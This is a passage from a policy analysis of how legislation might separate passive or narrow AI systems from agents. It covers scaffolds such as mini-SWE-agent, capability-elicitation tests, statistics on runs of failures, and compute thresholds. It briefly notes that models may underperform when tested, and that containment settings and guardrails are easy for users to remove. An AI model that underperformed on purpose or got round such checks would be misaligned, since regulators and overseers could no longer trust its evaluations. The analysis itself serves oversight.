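A newer test gives similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in a harder benchmark and cut off the agents' internet access, because some had been copying solutions from the web. With mini-SWE-agent, the Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the 642 remaining tasks and 88% of the 51 hardest. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 in Claude Code, Anthropic's much larger scaffold, but the two results differ in model as well as scaffold.

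The loop can also be used for tasks other than programming. *You don't need long context* (2026) keeps the same loop and shell for these tasks and changes only the instructions, the environment and the rules for submitting an answer.

Containment is also a setting in the scaffold. mini-SWE-agent runs each command separately, so a user can move it into a sealed container by replacing one function call with another. Reversing that edit lets it run directly on the user's computer. If a developer tells a regulator that its agent works only in a container, a customer with the code could undo that restriction in a minute.

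### What the loop adds

The skill to fix software comes from the model, not the loop. With nearly identical scaffolding, the models on Vals AI's list solved between 7.8% and 97% of the problems. To do well, a model must already know the shell's commands, break the problem into parts, make sense of error messages and recognize when it has finished.

Part of this comes from training models to act as agents. In 2024 the SWE-agent team put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces for the model, but a year later they found that better models no longer needed most of it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly optimize some models for particular scaffolds during training. A model sold purely as a text generator may therefore have had a lot of training as an agent.

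The loop gives the model the opportunity to use these abilities. It turns the model's output into actions, returns the results to the model, keeps a record, and continues without waiting for a person. A model that can't use this opportunity gains little from the loop. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison on three small models in which a minimal shell could do worse than asking the model directly for an answer.

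How much more an elaborate scaffold adds than a simple one depends on the task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by the length of task a model could complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code, which did better in 50.7% of resamplings of the data. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's general-purpose scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. On Vals AI's list, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of problems with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex.

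There are exceptions, though. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another on a test of mobile programming, but the test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is between one success and six. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* summarizes a more troubling study, which found gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds for the same model on a test of general assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable model gained the most, although the study's author had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold.

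Testing a model in a simple loop therefore gives a regulator a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that completes long tasks with a 100-line scaffold is clearly capable of them, but one that fails might still succeed with a better scaffold.

### Why people prefer agents

Holden Karnofsky made the classic case for building tools, which Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool then displays the result for a person to consider, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can usually separate the two steps, and thought that very capable AI running in "tool mode" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

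Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, thinks tools will lose to agents partly because agents are more useful. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As programs improve, removing the person becomes the largest gain left. Human review can also stop improving quality. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Within about a decade, players were often losing games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. People also mostly want results rather than advice about how to get them.

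His other, less obvious argument concerns intelligence. A system that can act can choose which examples to study, how long to think, when to look something up and which experiment to run next, while one that learns from a fixed set of data has to take the data as it comes. Medical trials show the benefit of this flexibility, since a trial that can stop once the evidence is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, since it can always decline to act, and can do better where acting helps.

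The proof shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, provided, as Gwern concedes, that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. It does not show that the agent is much better, or that it is worth the additional risk.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that he did not dispute that people would build useful agents. He sees tools and agents as specialized for different jobs more than as competitors. He argued that training a very large model to predict static data is hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot.

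Gwern and Barak disagree partly about what counts as agency. Gwern includes choices inside a network, such as the attention mechanism by which a language model gives some parts of its input more weight than others. By that definition, Barak's predictor is already somewhat agentic, but legislators are unlikely to regulate a system for using attention. The rise in mini-SWE-agent's scores does not show who is right. The loop hardly changed, so the models must have improved, but developers had both trained better predictors and given them more practice with tools, and either could explain the gain.

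Even if Barak is right, his reply does not support a law that favors tools. If nearly all the intelligence is in a predictor with no agency of its own, a developer can sell that predictor as a tool, and the agency it lacks is easy to add. Gwern's economic argument explains why a customer would add it.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to quantify this incentive. He compared two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers completely, and the agents' owners can make more of them.

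The difference appears in his equations for an economy's total output, Y:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

Here K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of output. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each one replaces, which Sytsma varied from 1 to 10. In both worlds AI raises A by speeding up research, but it adds to the workforce only in Agent World. There, N grows with investment in computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. At some point between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can begin to grow faster than the amount of hardware.

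Sytsma ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A gap of 2.6 points sustained for twenty years would make an economy only about 1.7 times as large, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably accounts for much of the rest. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs.

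Sytsma's assumptions largely determine that Agent World grows faster. Tool World can never have more workers than people, while Agent World can buy more, so he calls the faster growth unsurprising. He also assumes that Agent World has solved the problems of safety and control, and that the change causes no social disruption or political backlash. He presents the figures as an upper bound on the benefits of agents, not a forecast.

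Under the same assumptions, he estimated that forgoing agents until 2045 would be justified only if the unmodeled advantages of tools, such as safety and stability, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. That is a huge sum, but someone who takes a serious chance of catastrophe into account could value those advantages that highly.

A single company faces a different calculation, because it would collect much of the profit from replacing a tool with an agent, while strangers would bear most of the harm if the agent caused a disaster. Liability is meant to correct this, so Aguirre makes it strict for the most dangerous systems and relaxes it for passive ones. If the commercial gap between tools and agents is anywhere near as large as Sytsma's model suggests, exempting passive systems from a few reports or audits would not keep many companies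 from building agents. The difference in liability would have to be large, which would give companies a strong reason to get agents classified as passive.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for powerful AI without goals. It argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Each is a matter of degree. Removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI, and the paper's proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence while restricting the other two.

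The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. If someone asks whether a drug will lower blood pressure, the system is meant to return a probability and the reasoning behind it.

Bengio and colleagues define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another that the evidence does not dictate. A chess program has one, because it favors winning over losing. A program that only estimates probabilities does not, because there is a single correct estimate given its data and starting assumptions. Their design tries to leave the system nothing to choose:

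- Training has one best solution, so the ideal system has no room to pick a different answer because of the effect it would have.
- The developers fix the training objective in advance, and nothing that happens in the real world as a result of an answer feeds back into it.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next in which it could hold a long-term plan.
- Users can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist, so that it cannot make a forecast come true by announcing it.

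The restriction on affordances is simpler, since the system can only output probabilities. But a real network will approximate the ideal solution with some error, and Bengio and colleagues treat those errors as an important part of their research plan.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026) added a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, as they now call the system. Their approach requires developers to label the training text first. If a web page states that a certain stock will rise, the data would record that someone made this claim on a certain date, not that it is true. This labelling is supposed to stop the Predictor from absorbing the aims of the people who wrote its training data.

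The proof concerns a Predictor with a guardrail, a check that withholds an answer if releasing it seems too likely to cause harm. To get past the check, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible networks do this, and that no reward in training would lead toward them.

The result depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous networks are. It also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper sets out what the labeling must achieve but does not provide a finished method, so a regulator could not yet point to a system that has been through the whole process.

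The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by wrapping it in a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds in what happened. This is the loop from the start of this section with a different question. The user supplies the goal, the program supplies the means of acting, and the Predictor, which could remain perfectly honest and free of goals throughout, supplies only the intelligence. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system, and it leaves deliberate misuse outside its scope.

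Such use is partly intended. Bengio and colleagues want any agency a system needs to be in explicit scaffolding that people can audit, with the Predictor checking proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, whose benefits and harms the Predictor estimates before the agent acts. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that some choices remain under this design. Several forecasts may each come true if announced, as with a forecast of a bank run, and the scaffold then has to select one. Bengio and colleagues ask that such selections follow criteria written down in advance. An inspector could read those criteria, which is an advantage over looking for goals among billions of parameters.

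The guardrail also offers some protection against customers who build agents. A company that runs the Predictor on its own computers could use a second copy to block questions that seem likely to lead to harm. But anyone with a copy of the model can delete the guardrail along with the rest of the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures are not enough and call for legislation and legal incentives, so a legislature could not rely on their design alone to settle which systems are passive.

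### As sold, or as anyone could modify it

A statute that favors passive systems has to say whether it means passive when sold or passive whatever a customer does next.

A test of the system as sold is easy to apply, because an inspector can list the system's tools and permissions, but it is also easy to get around. A developer could sell access to a model that only returns text and publish a free 100-line loop on another website, which customers would connect to the model in an afternoon. The product would still pass the test, and the developer's description of it would be accurate.

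Aguirre tries to prevent this by also counting, in his definitions, what a system does after "modest modification" or "can easily be made to" do. Adding mini-SWE-agent is surely a modest modification, since it doesn't change the model. On Vals AI's list, 83 of the 88 combinations of model and scaffold solved more than half the problems. Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the problems that would take a person one to four hours. Under Aguirre's definitions, hardly any capable general model is passive.

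The two tests appear to give opposite results for GPT-4. Aguirre lists it as lacking strong autonomy, which was right for the model that OpenAI released in March 2023 to answer messages. But before the end of that month, programmers had wrapped it in AutoGPT, software that made it act as an agent, so GPT-4 probably fails the stricter test.

Aguirre could reply that those early agents didn't work very well. They often repeated themselves or lost track of the goal, and a system that attempts many-step tasks and fails is arguably not doing them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives some later evidence for this. It reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, solved 23% of SWE-bench problems with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its next action, and 39% with Agentless, which takes it through a fixed sequence of steps.

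On this reading, though, autonomy depends on how competent the model is, and whether a model counts as autonomous changes with the choice of test. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 39% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but none in DeepSWE, a newer test with longer tasks. A regulator might have called the model passive based on DeepSWE but not based on SWE-Bench Pro.

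| System | As sold | After a modest modification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in a chat window | Passive | Disputed, because agents built on it existed but were unreliable |
| A leading 2026 model that only returns text | Passive | Autonomous |
| The same model sold as a coding agent | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| AlphaFold | Passive | Passive, because it predicts protein structures and can't name the next action |
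| Bengio and colleagues' Predictor | Passive | Autonomous, unless a guardrail that users cannot remove prevents it |

The stricter test also undermines the structure of Aguirre's proposal, which treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. If a model is general and highly intelligent, someone can probably make it autonomous with a short program, so it would count as strong in all three. The safe harbor for passive systems would then protect mainly weak and narrow ones, which have their own safe harbors. A company that kept a powerful general model under close human supervision would not qualify, although the safe harbor was meant partly to encourage that choice.

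Legislators could ease the dilemma by defining a "modest modification" as anything a customer can do without changing the model's parameters, given the access the developer actually provides. As with narrow interfaces, the result would depend on who controls the model. A company that runs its own model could qualify by limiting the number of calls, prohibiting automated use and cutting off customers who ignore the prohibition. It would have to enforce these limits even on a chat window, because a program can type into one. A developer that lets people download a capable general model could not qualify.

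Alternatively, a court could decide after an accident whether the system was acting autonomously when it caused the harm. The court would need to examine only the scaffold that was running, not every scaffold that someone might build. Whether the model's developer or the customer who added the scaffold should pay is a separate question. But developers would not know in advance whether their systems qualified, which is also a problem with leaving the definition of an agent to the courts.

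## Testing a claim that a system is narrow or passive

Suppose a statute sets lighter duties for systems that customers cannot turn into agents with modest changes, and for systems that can do only a few tasks. A developer applying for either category must show that its system lacks an ability, and a regulator must decide what evidence to accept. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from the weakest to what could in principle be the strongest.

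| Evidence | What it can establish | Access it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents | What the developer claims and promises | None, or a power to demand records | Claims cost little to write |
| Code and permissions | What the system can reach and when it has to stop | Source code and the settings in use | Does not show how well the model uses what it can reach |
| Behavior in tests | That the system can do something, or how rarely it succeeded | Whatever access customers have | Covers only the tasks and scaffolds tried |
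| Model's internals | Skills or goals that tests failed to bring out | Parameters, internal activity, training records | The methods are immature |

### What developers disclose

Documents are useful mainly because a regulator can later hold the developer to them. If a developer states that its product never pays for anything without the user's approval, one unapproved payment proves the statement false. But a developer can make the same claim about a system it has never tested.

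California's frontier AI law, SB 53, depends heavily on documents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and lets government bodies check what they disclose. Such a law produces evidence only about the events and systems it covers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

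Developers disclose little when they have no legal duty to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety. It found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it.

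An empty field means the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run tests and kept them private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments.

The gaps were largest where people are least involved. Two thirds of the safety fields were empty for agents that automate business processes and 60% for agents that operate a web browser, compared with 44% for chat products. Many of the business agents, once a customer sets them up, start by themselves when an email arrives or a record changes. The browser agent Perplexity Comet is among the most autonomous agents in the index, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it.

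The first edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems. It found public results of internal safety tests for five and of external tests for six. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure improved.

The newer index also shows why a regulator should not accept one description for a whole product. On the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is an operator at Level 1 and an observer at Level 5. An ordinary chat may be at Level 1 while the same product's "deep research" mode runs at Levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but a customer can set them to run in the background without it. A developer could truthfully describe either product by its least autonomous setting, so a claim of passivity should cover every mode a customer can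 switch on.

### Reading the code and permissions

A regulator who doubts the documents can read the scaffold. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its code without running the agent, which costs less than testing and cannot set off a harmful action. The paper applies this method to AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, and rates five attributes as low, middle or high in autonomy.

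| Attribute | Low | High | What the raters looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | Whether code execution is switched off |
| Environment | Container with limits on internet access, memory and computing | Internet and the user's own machine | Whether code runs in a container |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | A maximum number of rounds or replies |
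| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | A setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never" |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Functions that log or display what happened |

Three researchers rated ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight scored high on actions, seven on environment, and seven on human involvement. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.64 over all attributes, which they call substantial agreement.

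However, it was only 0.30 for actions. Developers add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so a rater who looks only for AutoGen's settings can miss much of what an application can do. This is a serious weakness for a legal test, because a regulator most needs to know what an agent can do.

Human involvement was easier to agree on but harder to interpret. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one component that consults a person, while the components that do the work run without human involvement. Yet they scored Dream Team in the high group and GraphRAG in the low group. They also leave open whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, because the answer depends on what the person is approving.

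Defaults can mislead an inspector too. AutoGen runs code in a container unless the developer changes the setting, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode this default. A container also has internet access by default, so an agent inside one can still send data out or use an online account. The inspector therefore has to read the settings of the version customers run.

One advantage of code inspection is that it can sometimes show that a system lacks a capability. If a system cannot run code and none of its tools can move money, it cannot make a payment, however capable its model is. This holds only for the system as configured. It does not show whether a customer could later add a payment tool, which is what matters under the "modest modification" test.

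Reading the code also usually requires legal power. Casper and colleagues found released code for 33 of their 67 systems, many from universities. In the newer index, which concentrates on major commercial products, 23 of the 30 agents were fully closed.

### A wrapping test

To find out what a modification would do, a regulator can make the modification. A wrapping test attaches a standard scaffold to the model and records which tasks the resulting agent completes. It could run as follows:

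1. Get the access that a customer would have. For a model anyone can download, that means the parameters. For an online service, it means an ordinary account.
2. Attach a published scaffold, for which mini-SWE-agent is a possible choice, and then a more elaborate one.
3. Assign multistep tasks in a sealed test environment. Group them by how long they take a skilled person, and include work other than programming.
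4. Give no help, and set the same limit on steps and spending for every system.
5. Record the share of tasks completed in each group, and the reason for each failure.

The results might look like this for two models that both return only text. The figures are invented.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Small customer-service model | Leading general model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40% | 99% |
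| 15 minutes | 8% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 75% |

If the statute allowed a passive system to succeed on at most 5% of tasks that take an hour or more, the small model could qualify and the large one could not, even though both developers would describe their products in the same words. This kind of criterion is also stricter than the AI Agent Index's, which counts a system as pursuing complex goals if it can reliably make three tool calls on its own and accept a goal without step-by-step instructions. The small model might meet the Index's criterion.

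People often summarize such results by the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length would be a poor limit for a safe harbor, because a customer who can recognize a good result can keep retrying a task the model usually fails. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

The reasons for failure matter because some are easier to remove than others. An agent that misreads every error message needs a better model, but an agent whose developer trained it to decline may need only a little further training by someone who has its parameters.

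For an online service, the test should also cover the provider's defenses against automated use. A tester could open an account, write a script that types into the chat window, and count how many tasks the agent finishes before the provider notices and cuts it off. If the provider's claim depends on a ban on automated use, this test shows whether the ban works.

### The matching test for narrowness

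A tester can check whether a system is narrow by giving it tasks outside its stated domain. Suppose a firm releases a model for drafting insurance letters and says it removed the model's other skills. The tester would ask the model to solve chemistry problems, translate French and write Python programs, and would reject the firm's claim if the model did these well.

The tester should include tasks that the system could do indirectly, for example by writing and running code. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for coding, but Staufer and colleagues counted it as a general-purpose agent because it can do many other kinds of work this way. They left out agents they judged able to do only coding.

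A low score does not show that the skill is gone. When Michaud and colleagues tried to remove skills from models, a little retraining often partly restored them. The tester should therefore train the model further on each outside subject, within a fixed budget such as 1,000 examples and one day on a rented processor, and then test it on new questions.

Some skills are easy to learn from scratch, so the tester also needs a comparison. The tester could give the same training to a second model of the same size that never had the outside skills.

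| Score before training | Score after training | Comparison model after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not needed | Not needed | The model is not narrow |
| Low | Low | Low | The skill is absent or beyond this budget |
| Low | High | Low | The skill was still partly there |
| Low | High | High | The task is easy to learn |

In the last case, the firm might reasonably object that its system should not lose its category just because a skill is easy to teach. That objection is weak if the law is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, because a customer ends up with the same dangerous tool either way, but it is stronger if the law is meant to reward firms for building specialized products.

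If customers can use the model only online and the provider offers no further training, the relevant test is the one done before any retraining. A test after retraining would mainly show what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Either test will need new tasks regularly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. They built a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. A regulator could use a similar method to replace old tasks without changing the standard applicants must meet.

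### How hard the tester should try

Both tests depend on elicitation, a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score a model would reach with about as much extra training, prompting and computing as a motivated bad actor would use. Its reasons include that anyone with the parameters can easily remove today's safeguards by further training, and that someone may discover a technique after release that makes a model more capable than its developer thought.

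A model may also perform below its ability when someone tests it.

Gains from elicitation vary too much for a regulator to add a standard correction to test scores. In comparisons by METR and others, switching scaffolds sometimes affected a model's score greatly and sometimes hardly at all, and a tester who used only one scaffold could not tell which was true of their model.

A tester who puts in more effort will always find some further improvement, so there is no natural place to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the right amount of effort an open question. A regulator would have to set a limit by convention, such as allowing the tester two weeks and $50,000 per applicant. The limit would be arbitrary, but applicants would know it beforehand and all face the same one.

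Independent testers should do the elicitation, and the developer should not choose them. Unlike a company advertising its model, one that wants a passive or narrow classification benefits from a low score, and it can get one without cheating by stopping the elicitation early.

### What a run of failures proves

One clear success shows that a system can do a task, but failures show only that it did not do the task on those occasions. Statistics can turn a run of failures into a limit on the success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes comes from

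(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who sees 300 failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures.

That limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted with the same scaffold. The 300 failures don't establish the same limit for a better scaffold published next month, or for bookkeeping if all the tasks were programming.

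The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 results, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If the repeats add no information, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the limit for new tasks is about 10%. Machine time is cheap, so the main expense is writing and checking hundreds of different tasks.

A success rate below 1% can still matter when one success is enough, as in finding a way into a bank's network. Someone who runs a system with a 1% success rate 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

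A statute should therefore set a maximum success rate rather than require complete inability, which no test could confirm. Suppose the limit is 5% on hour-long tasks. Sixty failures in a row would give 95% confidence that a system's rate was below the limit, but a system with a true rate of 1% would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts and being wrongly denied the category. With 300 tasks, the regulator could allow up to eight successes and keep the same confidence, and the system with a 1% rate would pass more than 99% of the time.

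### Looking inside the model

Tests show how a system behaves in only some situations, but its parameters are the same in all of them. An inspector who could tell from the parameters which skills and goals a model has would not need to guess which task or scaffold might bring them out.

Current methods fall well short of this. A probe like the one Arghal and colleagues trained might find traces of chemistry in the insurance-letter model, which would give a tester reason to test further. Finding no traces would prove little, because the model might store the skill in a form the probe can't detect.

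Training records are easier to interpret and may be more useful at present. If a developer spent months rewarding its model for completing tasks with a command shell, that is strong evidence against the claim that the model only answers questions. Records of the training data can also show whether a supposedly narrow model began as a general one.

These tests require access that companies guard closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw internal evidence about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Access did not remove the uncertainty, because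 METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. This arrangement would help a regulator that lacks expert staff. But a company that invites evaluators can also set their terms, and a developer applying for lighter duties should not be able to withhold the evidence that decides its application. A statute could require the developer to show the regulator everything while letting it keep that evidence from the public.

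### Errors and the burden of proof

Even a good test will put some systems in the wrong category. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 developers each submit one system for the passive category, and 100 of the systems do not belong in it. If a test correctly rejects 80% of those 100 and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 900, it will admit 20 systems that should have been rejected and reject 45 that should have been admitted.

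| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not belong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Belongs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

About 2% of the approved systems are misfits, and 36% of the rejected ones are genuine. A developer who complains of wrongful rejection therefore has a fair chance of being right, even though the test rejects only one genuine system in twenty.

These shares depend on who applies. Lower liability is worth most to the makers of powerful agents, so many applications may be for systems that don't belong in the category. If 400 of the 1,000 systems did not belong, the same test would approve 80 of them along with 570 of the 600 that did, and 12% of the approved systems would not belong.

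The burden of proof determines which duties apply when the evidence is unclear. If the regulator has to prove that a system is not passive, the lighter duties apply in doubtful cases, and people may be injured by systems that should have been under the heavier ones. Shifting the burden to the developer means the heavier duties apply in those cases, even to developers whose systems are passive but who can't prove it.

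Suppose that moving the burden to the developer makes the test stricter, so that it catches 95% of misfits but rejects 20% of genuine systems. Among the original 1,000 applicants, the number of misfits approved falls from 20 to 5, and the number of genuine systems rejected rises from 45 to 180. The stricter test prevents 15 wrong approvals but adds 135 wrong rejections, which is worthwhile if approving a misfit does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a genuine system. That is probably true of a system that could help cause a disaster, but it may not be true of a scheduling assistant.

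Another reason to put the burden on developers, as Aguirre would, is that wrongful rejections are more likely to be corrected than wrongful approvals. A developer whose system is wrongly rejected knows about it, has the relevant records and can appeal. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone gets hurt.

Appeals need limits, though. If all 125 rejected developers retook the test and errors on the two attempts were independent, about 43 of the 45 genuine systems would pass, but so would 16 of the 80 misfits. The number of misfits approved would rise from 20 to 36, and a third attempt would add more. The regulator should ask for new evidence or a changed system before it repeats a test, and should take the earlier results into account.

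A strict burden also favors large companies. A university group with a small narrow model may not be able to pay for 300 tasks and two weeks of elicitation, even if its system obviously qualifies. A cheap first check would help by sparing such applicants the full procedure.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute is the usual candidate for that easy check, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, calls it a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, and one of Aguirre's safe harbors depends on it.

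Training compute can serve as a proxy only for a system's weakness. It does not show whether a system is passive, because a model's training compute is the same whether it runs in a chat window or in a loop. It also does not show whether a model is narrow, because a weather model can take more compute than some general language models, as the European Commission's examples illustrate.

Outsiders cannot easily check the compute figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator would need the company's records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload with its processor-hours, type and other details, so that auditors can check how much computing goes to research and how much to other uses. They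 consider the basic version too easy to cheat but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tries to deceive the auditors. An error of that size would matter little for a threshold set in powers of ten. A more serious problem would be a company hiding a whole training run under another label.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

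Progress in training methods has the opposite effect, because developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. Raising the threshold to keep the number of models manageable would then exempt models more capable than those it originally covered.

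*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses the same threshold, so most of those models would not have brought Anthropic under the bill. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher.

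backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. The post calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 still separates the very top of the range from the rest, but it exempts many models that would easily fail a wrapping test.

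In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Much of a model's practice as an agent can happen in that stage, so loss would be a poor check on a claim of passivity.

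*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations to help determine which safeguards they need. For a favored category, exceeding a compute threshold could therefore trigger the full set of tests, but staying below it should not be enough for an exemption. To spare small developers the cost of a full safety case, a regulator could run a short wrapping test on their models at public expense. The university group's protein model would fail every multistep task within an hour, while a small but capable language model would start completing them.

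## When an approved system changes

A regulator tests a system at one point in time, but the system keeps changing afterwards. A service that only answers questions in January could be placing orders by July. It might leave its category through any of these changes:

| Change | Who knows | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The provider, and customers if it tells them | The provider |
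| A deployer adds tools or permissions | The deployer | The deployer, or the provider if its product can block new tools |
| A customer wraps the model through a programming interface, which lets software send it text and read the replies | The customer, and perhaps the provider, from the pattern of requests | The provider, by limiting or closing the account |
| Someone modifies downloaded weights, the file that holds a model's parameters | That person | Almost nobody else, because the provider has no control over the copy |

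In every case, the regulator learns of the change only if someone reports it or an inspector finds it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that a provider with many customers may find it impossible to monitor everything those customers build. The provider may also prefer not to look, if finding a wrapped copy of its system could move that system out of a lighter regulatory category.

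### When a deployer becomes the provider

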